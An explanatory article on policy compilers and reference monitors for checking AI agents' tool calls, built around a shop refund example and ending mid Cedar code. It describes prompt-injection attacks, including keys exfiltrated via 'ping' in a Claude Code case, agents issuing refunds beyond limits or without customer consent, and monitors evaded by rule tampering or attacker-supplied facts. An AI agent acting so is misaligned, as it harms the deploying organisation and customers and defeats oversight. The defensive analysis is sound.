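# Policy compilers and configurations for AI agents, and what a guarantee of authorised action depends on

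## What has to hold for an agent to stay within its authorised actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out by sending an email, editing a file, querying a database or paying out money. Any such operation with an effect outside the model is an action. The authorised set is the set of actions that the organisation deploying the agent intends to allow in a given situation.

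An agent can go beyond its authorised actions because its model misreads the task or pursues it in a way nobody wanted. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads (prompt injection). Developers train models to resist such attacks, which makes the attacks succeed less often. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, argues that training alone cannot support a guarantee because persistent attackers have kept getting past it. The paper proposes treating the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and checking the agent's actions outside the model.

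That check needs a policy, which is a set of explicit rules, written in prose or a formal language, about which actions the agent may take. It also needs a reference monitor, the component that receives every proposed action and allows or blocks it according to the policy. The guarantee then depends on several conditions rather than on the model's good behaviour, and a single refund can illustrate them.

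### One refund, from the written rule to the payment

Suppose that a shop runs a support agent under this written rule: the agent may refund up to $500 on the customer's own order. No machine can enforce that sentence as it stands. A policy compiler, a program that often has a language model inside, turns it into code. The code consists of predicates, named conditions that are true or false of an action and its circumstances:

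`allow refund(order, amount) if owner(order) = customer(session) and amount ≤ 500`

Everything else falls under default deny, the rule that an action stays blocked unless some rule allows it.

The shop's engineers then install the rule and, in doing so, choose a configuration: which version of the rule is live, whether the monitor blocks violations or only logs them, which tools and network addresses the agent can reach, and which program holds the credentials for the payment service.

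A customer now writes that a $120 lamp arrived broken, and the model proposes a refund of $120 on order 7731. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalises what a monitor does at this point. The monitor suspends the tool call *t*, computes the state *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*) that the call would produce from the current state *s*, and applies a predicate Π that maps each state to Allow or Block. On Block, the monitor discards the projected state and returns feedback so that the agent can try something else. For the lamp, the monitor looks up order 7731, finds that it belongs to the customer in the conversation, confirms that 120 is below 500, and forwards the request to the payment service, which moves the money. The payment service is the executor, the component that makes the action take effect.

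### Where the reference monitor comes from

The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which described the reference monitor for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the threat was a user with legitimate access who wrote programs to subvert the operating system. The study set three requirements for the reference monitor mechanism: it must be tamper proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

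Systems of the time failed these requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system ran mostly with that check turned off. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Anderson also put little weight on hiring teams to attack a system, because a successful attack reveals a flaw but a failed one leaves the system's security unknown. The same caution applies to any agent defence supported only by a list of failed attacks.

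Anderson reasoned that any programs the check doesn't cover become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. That apparatus is now called the trusted computing base (TCB), and it consists of all the components whose failure can break the guarantee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the monitor and the policy. The shop's TCB also includes the database that records who owns an order, the place where the configuration is stored and, unless somebody checks its output, the policy compiler. Anderson had likewise required ordinary compilers either to be certified free of hidden "trap-doors" or to have their output checked independently.

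In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described "always invoked" as the principle of complete mediation, which means that no action takes effect unless it passes the monitor. They added that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust saved results of earlier checks because authority may have changed since.

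They favoured default deny because its mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse access, and somebody soon complains, whereas a faulty rule that excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They also recommended least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges that the job requires. The support agent, for instance, needs to be able to request refunds but not to change a customer's bank details. Least privilege limits the loss when another safeguard fails.

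### Seven conditions, and how each one fails

The shop wants every effect of the agent to lie inside the authorised set. That follows if these conditions hold together:

1. The formal policy allows only what the shop intends.
2. The deployed rules allow only what the formal policy allows.
3. Every action passes the monitor.
4. The facts on which the monitor decides are true.
5. The executor carries out the action that the monitor checked, and that action is still authorised.
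6. The tool does no more than it declares.
7. Nobody can tamper with the monitor or its rules.

If the conditions hold, every effect the agent has had came from an action that passed the monitor. The monitor was intact and allowed the action after applying the deployed rules to true facts. Those rules allow nothing beyond the formal policy, and the policy allows nothing beyond what the shop intended. The executor then performed that same action while it was still authorised, and the tool added nothing to it. If any one of these conditions fails, this argument no longer shows that the agent stayed within its authorised actions.

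The formal policy can allow too much even when it appears to match the prose. For example, the shop might mean $500 per order but the compiler might write $500 per call, which would let a customer with a $1,200 order collect three refunds of $400. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes this weakness in a support agent that needs human approval for larger refunds. The agent could achieve the same monetary effect by splitting a refund into small credits or changing what the customer is entitled to. The paper proposes requiring approval for any action that uses the capability to disburse value, whichever tool the agent calls.

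Configuration errors are harder to notice. For example, an engineer might raise the live limit to $5,000 for a test and forget to restore it. Reviewing the formal policy would not reveal the mistake.

Mediation fails if the agent also has a general web-request tool and can read the payment service's key, because the model can then call the payment service directly. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports trials in which a support agent had a direct refund tool with no platform limit. An operator asked for an immediate $1,200 refund, and the agent should have escalated the request, but a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials.

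A monitor that applies its rules correctly can still allow an unauthorised action if its inputs are false. Suppose it takes the customer's identity from a field the model fills in. If a cleverly worded message gets the model to enter someone else's account number, the check that the order belongs to the customer will pass.

A correct approval can also become outdated before the action takes effect. For example, the monitor might approve the $120 refund, and a human colleague might then refund the same order by telephone before the payment service acts. Some designs therefore add executor-side re-validation, in which the executor checks that this exact action is still authorised as it takes effect.

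For the behaviour of tools, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, supply a precise condition. Req(*a*) is the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified as the request in action *a*, and Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set that *a* actually produces in state *S*. The requirement is

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*).

If an update to the shop's refund tool makes it send a $20 voucher with every refund, the request still reads "refund $120", but the effects now include a voucher that the monitor never checked. Something similar happened in one of the eleven real attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping` without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and pass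 them to `ping`, and the address look-up that `ping` triggers carried them to the attacker's server. The position paper classes this as a failure of least privilege and of information flow. It also fits Zhang and Zhang's condition if we treat the request as a connectivity test.

The most direct failure is tampering with the rules. If the shop keeps its rules in a file that the agent's file tool can write to, the model can change the refund limit from 500 to 5000 before it asks for the refund.

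Part of this chain has a proof. Zhang and Zhang let *B* be a ceiling of effects that the user fixes when granting authority, and *P*ₜ the portion of it that is active at time *t*. For every action that the monitor admits, they derive

Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ⊆ Req(*a*ₜ) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*.

Every protected effect therefore lies within some ceiling that a user issued. The theorem assumes complete mediation, the condition on tools above, delegated authority that stays under a ceiling, and a monitor outside the agent's control. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) likewise treats complete mediation, protection of the verifier and the absence of other execution paths as assumptions about the deployment, so somebody has to establish them for each installation. Zhang and Zhang also state that their result does not show that an action serves the user's intent. If the shop sets the ceiling too high, it can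 lose money even though the theorem holds.

### When a formal policy matches the prose

The hardest condition to check is that the formal policy captures the intention behind it, because that intention is expressed in ordinary language. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people who must translate their protection needs into a radically different specification language will make errors. Language models also make errors when they do this translation.

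*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the criterion of correctness for a compiler. The natural-language source *N* and the formal policy *P* must agree on the authorisation decision in every state that the deployment can reach. For every such state *s* and every action *a*:

*N* authorises *a* in *s* ⇔ *P* allows *a* in *s*.

The right-to-left direction of the formula rules out over-permission, in which the machine allows something outside the authorised set, and the left-to-right direction rules out over-refusal, in which the machine blocks something inside it. The chain of conditions above needs only the first, so mutual entailment is a stronger condition than the chain requires.

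AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a documentation page for the policy language that Amazon uses to control agents' access to tools, contains a small mismatch between a written requirement and its code. The requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the code tests `amount < 500`. The two disagree only at exactly $500, so a tester who tried $499 and $501 would find no fault. Another AWS page words its refund rule as "less than $500", which the same comparison would match. The error is harmless, and the written requirement is clear enough that anyone can see the code is wrong.

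The shop's sentence, "Up to $500 on the customer's own order", is less clear. It doesn't specify whether the limit applies to one refund or to all refunds on the order, or whether someone who received the lamp as a gift counts as the owner. In those states *N* yields no single decision, so *P* has nothing to agree with until the shop chooses a reading. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes more generally that an utterance does not always have a single formal counterpart.

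Human annotators also differ in how they read policy sentences. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison in which an independent second annotator did not always give a sentence the same rule type as the first. Agreement was κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high, but it covers only the rule type. An exact match on the full rule also requires the same name for every actor, action and resource. A compiler scored against one annotator's answers can therefore lose marks for a legitimate reading.

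A second language model can make the comparison, but the result then depends on how that model interprets the prose. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares its compiled rules with the decisions of a model that reads the prose, and describes the result as consistency with that model's interpretation. It also tests for coverage (every relevant requirement appears in the formal policy) and faithfulness (a requirement justifies every generated rule). To test faithfulness, a translator that has not seen the original requirement turns the rule back into prose, which is then compared with the requirement. A compiler that dropped "own order" would probably fail on coverage. A compiler that confused $500 per call with $500 per order could pass both tests, because a loose back-translation of either version reads much like the original.

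*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that tools which ask the user to resolve ambiguities reduce translation errors but don't eliminate them, and that new domains have no reference answers to test against. One of its suggestions, which doesn't require reference answers, is to generate two candidate translations and have a model checker search for a case that satisfies only one of them. For the refund rule, the case might be an order on which the shop has already refunded $400 when the agent proposes $300 more. A shop manager can immediately say whether the rule should allow that refund, without reading formal logic.

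Nobody can directly check that the prose and the policy entail each other, so the position paper divides the work into three open problems. Grounding means first settling the vocabulary of predicates, including who counts as an owner. Checkability means restricting the form of the prose or the policy until comparing the two is reliable enough to be useful, though still probabilistic. Synthesis means building compilers that come with a bound on how far the policy and the prose may still diverge.

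### Determinism and the two errors of enforcement

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, hold that authorisation security requires a monitor that contains no language model and is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same decision for the same action, facts and rules. Their monitor is a function σ that takes an action type from a finite list, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. They state as a theorem that if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs, however persuasive, can cause the execution of an action that σ denies or that is missing from the list.

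The guarantee depends mostly on the theorem's "if" clause, which requires correct implementation, including complete mediation. The theorem also takes the content of σ as given, so a deterministic rule with a mistaken limit of $5,000 will let a $3,000 refund through every time. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security from overall safety, since an authorised action can still do harm.

Engineers can inspect and repair a deterministic policy more easily than a model acting as judge. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that a model used as a monitor still takes the text of the action it judges as input, so an attacker who influences that text can try to influence the verdict. But notions such as "sensitive" or "harmful" are hard to express in formal rules because their meaning depends on context, so a designer who excludes models from the monitor has to approximate them with lists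 and labels.

The $1,200 refund experiment also shows that enforcing a limit does not ensure that an agent acts correctly. In another condition, *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gave the agent a support role with a platform limit of $500 per call. No refund above $500 went through in 60 trials, but only one attempt above the limit tested the block directly, so this result is weak evidence that the enforcement is strong. In nine trials the agent issued a $500 partial refund that the customer had not accepted, which the limit did not prevent because it did not cover the customer's consent.

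A monitor that blocks every action satisfies all seven conditions but is useless. It would get a perfect score in an evaluation that counts only the forbidden actions that got through. Evaluators therefore need to measure both the share of unauthorised actions that the monitor allows and the share of authorised actions that it blocks. Lowering the shop's limit to $50 would reduce the possible loss but also turn away the customer with the broken lamp. Blocking too many authorised actions can also weaken security. Zhang and Zhang observe that a narrow, fixed grant eventually either stops a useful agent from finishing its work or brings back repeated requests for confirmation, which people grow tired of and approve.

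*Kairos* (2026) attributes part of this trade-off to monitors that can only release or refuse an effect. Such a monitor must decide at once, often with approximate information about where a request came from and what the user wanted, so it must err towards releasing or refusing. *Kairos* adds the option of holding an effect and deciding later. This requires a staging area for held effects. The monitor must also notify the agent if it later refuses one, or the agent may tell the customer that a refused refund is on its way.

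## NOMOS and the errors a language model makes when it compiles written rules

The shop's refund rule is one sentence, but a real support policy has many, and each can affect several tools. This makes it appealing to have a language model translate them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a policy compiler that does this and treats the model's rules as untrusted until ordinary code has checked them. Other systems check the translation with logic tools, as FORGE does for its rules, but the checks in NOMOS only compare sets of names.

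NOMOS also counts the errors these checks found. The nearest earlier measurement it identifies comes from AgentSpec, a system that enforces rules on agents at run time. NOMOS reports that the rules a language model wrote for AgentSpec's embodied agents (agents that act in a physical or simulated space) had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. These figures mean few false alarms and many more misses, but they don't show why any particular rule fails.

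NOMOS is a preprint from a company, Corners, which made all the measurements itself. Corners has published the compiled rules, the policies it wrote, and summary results, but not the compiler or the monitor. Outsiders can therefore inspect every rule the monitor enforced but cannot regenerate them.

### τ²-bench and AgentDojo

The tests use two public benchmarks. One of them, τ²-bench, has an agent do customer service for a customer played by a language model. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the right state. The airline domain has 50 tasks and the retail domain has 114. Yu and colleagues used a third domain, telecom, for development.

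AgentDojo tests how agents handle prompt injection. It gives an agent ordinary tasks in four suites (banking, Slack messaging, travel booking, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files) and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Each attack pairs one user task with one attacker's goal, and the attack success rate is the share of these pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack.

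### From a clause to a rule

NOMOS stores each rule as a tuple:

*r* = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

The clause is the policy sentence behind the rule, which lets an auditor trace the rule to its source. The tools are those the rule guards. The type is either forbidden, which blocks a guarded call while the predicate is true, or precondition, which blocks the call until the predicate is true. The compiler turned the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a forbidden rule that has the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` and guards the tool `update_reservation_flights`.

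In NOMOS, the language model can use only predicates from a fixed vocabulary, which has 34 predicates for the three τ²-bench domains. People write this vocabulary by hand in advance, along with the code that evaluates each predicate. They also fill in two tables. Enable[π] lists the tools that can lift a block based on predicate π, and Reads[π] lists the arguments that π inspects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this work grounding and counts it among the open problems.

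Compilation then takes four passes. PARSE splits the policy into clauses. EXTRACT, the only pass that uses a language model, restricts the model to statements of the form "block when (condition)", with the condition drawn from the closed vocabulary. Ordinary code then works out the rule's type. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely and sometimes inverted them, blocking the permitted case. Yu and colleagues report that this error disappeared with the closed vocabulary. EXTRACT runs five times because the model's output still varies between runs.

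RESOLVE checks every candidate rule. Let *S* be the tools in the domain, *W* the tools that change something, and *P*ₜ the parameters of tool *t*. For a candidate with predicate π and guarded tools *T*, the algorithm does the following:

1. Reject the candidate if its condition is not in the vocabulary.
2. Reject it if π needs a tool to lift the block and *S* contains no such tool.
3. Remove from *T* any tool that does not exist. A wildcard meaning "all tools" survives only for predicates that apply globally.
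4. If π concerns the user's confirmation, keep only the tools in *W*.
5. If π reads arguments, remove every tool *t* for which Reads[π] ∩ *P*ₜ = ∅.
6. Remove the tools in Enable[π].
7. Reject the candidate if *T* is now empty.

A further check looks for rules that require contradictory states of the same tool. The remaining rules go to a vote, which keeps a combination of type, predicate and tool only if a majority of the five samples produced it. MATERIALIZE then writes the rules and a log of every repair and rejection.

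### A rule that blocked its own precondition

The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The blocked tools included `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which are the only tools that can authenticate a user, so every tool would have stayed blocked in every retail conversation.

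A person reading the rule might well approve it, because it follows the sentence closely and a human employee would know to make the exception. Step 6 of the algorithm makes the exception mechanically by removing the two look-up tools from the guarded set. The repaired rule still guards the ten others. The same defect appeared in 4 of the 53 retail candidates.

However, the check examines only one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass it and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would lift the other's block. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair in their own vocabulary, and the monitor loaded it without reporting an error.

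### How often each defect occurred

The language model for these compilations was Gemma 4 26B, an open model that a company can run on its own machines. The counts for the two evaluation domains were:

| Outcome for candidate rules | Airline | Retail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deadlock, repaired | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation required for read-only tools, repaired | 5 | 0 |
| Predicate reads an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
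| No tool in the domain can lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| Wildcard with no definite scope | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural defects** | **29** | **7** |
| Names only tools that do not exist | 0 | 0 |
| Too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicate of another candidate | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |
| **All candidates** | **79** | **53** |

The repaired candidates went on to the vote, so the rows overlap. Structural defects affected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones. Most of the candidates lost in the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules were duplicates, because the same rule turned up in several of the five samples. No candidate was rejected for inventing a tool. The defective rules named real tools and would have run, which makes them harder to spot than rules that name invented tools.

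A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues gave the airline policy to a frontier model, which produced 91 candidate rules at a cost of $1.02. Six had a predicate that read an argument the tool did not accept. The compiler then emitted 15 rules, one of which required authentication, although the airline domain has no authentication tool. That rule applied to all 14 airline tools, so it would have blocked every call. The monitor caught the error when it loaded the rule file, because it repeats most of the structural checks at that point.

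NOMOS tests the effect of switching off RESOLVE's checks on a separate, frozen pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates. With every check on, the pool yielded 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. With every check off, it yielded 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules, of which 8 and 3 could not function. Removing only the confirmation check left eight read-only airline tools under a confirmation rule, so a customer would have had to approve looking up a flight's status.

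A rule "cannot function" if it creates a deadlock, imposes a block that no tool can lift, or refers to an argument that the tool lacks. RESOLVE checks for exactly these three defects, so it isn't surprising that none were left when it was on. The number that appeared without it is more informative. Neither figure measures whether a rule that functions is also correct.

### When a fact is missing

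The monitor bases its decisions on stored facts, which come only from fields in real tool results and from the user's own messages. An agent's claim that the customer has agreed doesn't count. Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one airline run, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent immediately tried again. The monitor blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation.

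When the monitor lacks a fact, the type of rule determines which error it makes. A precondition blocks the call because nothing has shown that the condition is met, while a forbidden rule allows the call because nothing has shown that its predicate is true. Suppose the shop wants to withhold refunds on disputed orders, but the list of disputes is unavailable. A precondition that the order be undisputed will block every refund. A rule that forbids refunds on disputed orders will allow them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder expected this kind of error to go unnoticed.

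NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. But it does not use default deny for the policy as a whole. If no rule guards a tool, the monitor allows calls to it, so any clause the compiler misses goes unenforced without warning.

The AgentDojo tests produced a silent failure. The predicate `recipient_unknown` reads an argument named `recipient` and is true when the user has not named the recipient and the recipient does not appear in the transaction history. The compiler attached it to the tool `send_email`, whose argument is named `recipients`. In the AgentDojo version of the monitor, a forbidden rule never fires if its argument is missing, so the mismatched name disabled the rule. Five of the six rule-and-tool combinations for the workspace suite were inactive in this way. Attacks there succeeded in 7.7% of pairs, compared with 7.3% without a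 monitor.

Yu and colleagues added a check that compares the argument names and, if they don't match, substitutes a broader predicate. This predicate blocks any write whose target the user did not name. In the Slack suite, where the repair was the only difference between the two rule sets, executed attacks fell from 15 of 105 pairs to none. The share of benign tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. An agent with no monitor completed 90.5% of them.

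*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check whose wording mishandled a missing fact. The paper's system, JevAct, checks an agent's proposed actions before they run. Its compiler turns the policy into code and yes-or-no questions, and a separate model answers the questions with probabilities. For a telecom step that enables roaming, the compiler wrote a check that treated the step as settled if roaming was on "or the user is not traveling". The step therefore looked settled even when nobody had asked the customer about travel. The compiler's instructions now state that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out.

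At run time, JevAct is biased towards permitting actions. Its check on write calls counts the model's answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. After two rejected proposals, it lets the next one through without a check, so that the agent can't get stuck. This can make an agent more reliable, but it gives up complete mediation.

### Replaying the rules over old conversations

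A rule can pass every structural check and still forbid the wrong thing. Under the telecom policy, the agent must make sure a bill is overdue before asking the customer to pay it. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests when a bill is overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations of an agent that had no monitor. For each combination of rule and tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that the benchmark scored as successful. The faulty combination would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same predicate guarded `resume_line`, which reactivates a suspended phone line, and would have refused none of its 44 calls. The repair is therefore to detach the rule from the payment-request tool and keep it on `resume_line`.

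The replay needs only recorded conversations, which a company may already have, and no language model or invented test cases. Yu and colleagues used 250 recorded runs for airline and 456 each for retail and telecom. The method is still a coarse filter, because it flags a combination only at a refusal rate of 90%, a threshold that they explain by pointing to this one faulty rule. No combination in the airline or retail domains reached it. The highest rate was for flight bookings, where the rules would have refused 5 of 6 calls, mainly because the unmonitored agent often made several changes after one confirmation.

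One mistaken airline rule got through. The policy lets basic-economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, but the rule blocks every use of `update_reservation_flights` for basic economy, including cabin changes. The predicate was accurate and the tool was the right one, but combining them blocked more than the policy clause prohibits. NOMOS reports four false refusals of this kind in successful runs.

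JevAct filters more strictly, dropping any question that would have flagged more than 10% of a tool's logged calls. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. The filter is meant to discard questions that the model can't answer well from the available evidence. But if an unprotected agent often breaks a rule, a correct question about that rule will also flag many calls, and the filter could remove it. NOMOS's 90% threshold has the opposite weakness, because it would pass a rule that wrongly refuses half of all legitimate calls.

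### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues measured violations using reference rules that they wrote by hand, separate from the rules the monitor enforced. They applied these reference rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail, to the recorded conversations and counted only calls that change the database.

In the airline domain, violations fell from 66.3% of these calls (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). In retail, they fell from 30.8% (188 of 611) to 6.9% (40 of 582). The most common violation was changing something without the confirmation the policy requires.

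The size of the fall depends partly on how one reads the confirmation clause. The reference rules require a fresh "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover a batch of announced changes, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%, which are smaller but still large improvements.

The airline agent also made only a third as many changes under the monitor, but its task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which suggests that it was not simply doing less of its job. The gain is statistically clear only for repeated success, such as solving a task in two, three or four trials. Forbidden changes in this domain usually leave the database in the wrong state, so blocking them gives the agent a chance to recover. In retail, success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

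The reference rules also have gaps. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged a sample of 160 calls against the policy and agreed with the reference rules only about half the time. Of the 77 disagreements on clauses that the reference rules cover, the NOMOS paper attributes 30 to the judge's errors on facts that the transcript settles and 43 to different interpretations. Three were real misses by the reference rules, and one remained unresolved. Adding two retail rules to cover the misses raised the retail rate under the monitor from 3.3% to the 6.9% above, because the compiler had missed the same two clauses.

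Both sets of rules also contain the basic-economy mistake. The handwritten reference rule blocks cabin changes just as the compiled one does, so comparing the two could not expose the error. Correcting it would make little difference to the airline result, but the error shows that two rule sets can agree because they share a misreading. The figures also cover only the rules that somebody encoded. The compiler found candidate rules in 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

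### What the protection cost in useful work

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each suite and compiled it. The results for the agent with no monitor and with the final rules were:

| Suite | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
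| Workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, because those suites have only 16 and 20 user tasks. The Slack and workspace losses are too large for that.

The difference comes from how the agent identifies its target in each job. A banking customer usually names the person to pay, or has paid them before. In Slack, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted, and the agent has to get the link from Bob's message. An attacker's link would also arrive in a message. A rule that only accepts targets named by the user can't distinguish the two links, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no tuning of the rule would change this. A company that applied the same rules to an agent handling open-ended messages would probably turn them off within a day.

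The zero for banking also needs a qualification. Across the standard and adaptive attacks, the agent tried to send money to the attacker or use the attacker's password in 183 pairs, and the monitor blocked it every time. But in 8 of the 288 standard-attack pairs, the injected instructions led the agent to pay somebody who was already in the customer's transaction history. The policy allows payments to known recipients, and the predicate that should check whether the user asked for a payment accepts any payment to a known recipient, even if the user didn't ask for it.

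A weak predicate also explains the one executed attack in the travel suite. The policy allows a calendar event only if the user asked for its title and participants. The compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for some change, and this user had asked the agent to send an email. The monitor therefore let the agent add an injected hotel booking to the calendar. RESOLVE could not detect this error because the rule could still function. The other four successful attacks in the suite only required the agent to say something, which a monitor of tool calls doesn't cover.

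An attacker could also send the customer a small payment to enter the transaction history as a known counterparty, an attack that AgentDojo cannot test. The monitor would then apply the rule as written and allow payments to the attacker's account, relying on a fact the attacker had supplied.

Corners wrote both the policies and the predicates for the AgentDojo tests. It wrote those for Slack, travel and workspace knowing the test suites, and it revised the banking policy after looking at runs without attacks. The AgentDojo results are therefore weaker evidence about an unfamiliar policy than the τ²-bench results, where the policies came with the benchmark.

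### Policies compiled from the user's request

A policy can also come from the user's latest request. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a new policy for each task, listing the tools and arguments the task needs. Everything else is denied by default.

In their example, a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the language model proposes a wider policy that includes the email-reading and Slack tools. When the agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows messages only to that name. One of the emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

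The danger is that the injected instruction could persuade the model to widen the policy again. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold, to compare each proposed policy *P′* with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any other update needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, whatever the language model proposes.

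*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that malicious tool results could lead Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions. The solver addresses this objection only if someone reviews the expansions and rejects the bad ones. A deployment that approves every expansion automatically is still vulnerable to such results.

In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first policy, without updates, reduced it to 2.5%. These are good results, but they mostly show that the language model wrote sensible policies. The tests don't measure what the solver adds when somebody refuses an expansion.

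Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking suite with Gemma as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and benign utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. The comparison comes from a competitor and uses a different model from the one in Progent's own tests. Twelve of the sixteen attacks that still succeeded came from two requests to pay a bill. The user had not said which account to pay, so a policy derived from the request could not specify the recipient. NOMOS blocked payments to the attacker's account in the same tasks because its rule came from the bank's policy. In one of them it also blocked the real payment, since the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

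*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies request-based policies in a setting with no attacker. Its benchmark has 600 office tasks in which the user reserves some actions for later approval. For example, the user might ask for a batch of vendor payments to be prepared but not sent. Supervisor agents pass the work down to other agents, and the user's restriction can get lost on the way. One of the paper's defences compiles the original request into a policy, stores that policy outside the chain of agents and checks every call against it.

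The policy must contain exactly one rule for each tool. A rule states the permitted scope and whether the tool may run now, only after approval, or never. The monitor rates the call's fit with the scope as 0 for a match, 1 for uncertain and 2 for a mismatch. It rates the timing on the same scale and acts on the higher number, allowing the call at 0, asking the user at 1 and denying the call at 2. If the language model omits, duplicates or garbles a rule, the tool gains no authority and the monitor asks the user to confirm. In NOMOS, by contrast, the call goes through if the rule is missing.

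This defence reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations, and task completion fell by 1.6 percentage points overall. The tests had no real users. Whenever the monitor asked for confirmation, the test software agreed and let the action run, but the scoring still counted the request as a successful interception. The result therefore depends on real users reading the question and refusing when necessary.

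A policy compiled from the request works badly when the request leaves out a detail that matters, as with the unpaid bill. It also does not protect the organisation from its own users. If a customer asks the shop for a $900 refund, a policy based on that request will allow it. Progent explicitly assumes that the user is benign. A policy compiled from a document can limit the refund to $500, but it fails when the compiler drops a clause or when legitimate work depends on targets that nobody could name in advance.

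Progent can combine an organisation's fixed rules with the policy for a task by applying the fixed rules first. The task policy can't allow a call that a fixed rule forbids. Shi and colleagues also claim that the combination never allows more than the fixed rules do alone, but their algorithm doesn't ensure this, because a call that matches no fixed rule passes to the task policy, which may allow it. The shop would therefore have to forbid refunds above $500 explicitly. If it only wrote a rule allowing refunds up to $500, a $900 refund would match no fixed rule, and the policy compiled from the customer's request could approve it.

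## Cedar and Amazon's AgentCore Policy

The Progent example shows that a rule allowing refunds up to $500 and a rule forbidding refunds above $500 can behave differently when combined with other rules. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a separate keyword for each kind of rule and defines how the two combine. AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore Policy, a service that checks agents' tool calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. As in NOMOS, a language model can draft the rules. AWS then passes the drafts to a logic solver, which can analyze every possible request at once.

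### A refund rule, line by line

*Writing policies in natural language*, in AWS's developer guide, converts a sentence that lets the user "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500 into the policy below. The comments are added here, and the gateway's address is shortened.

```
permit(                               // grant access if all of this holds:
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,  // the caller has a login token
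  action ==                           // the call is to this tool
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource ==                         // it goes through this gateway
    AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
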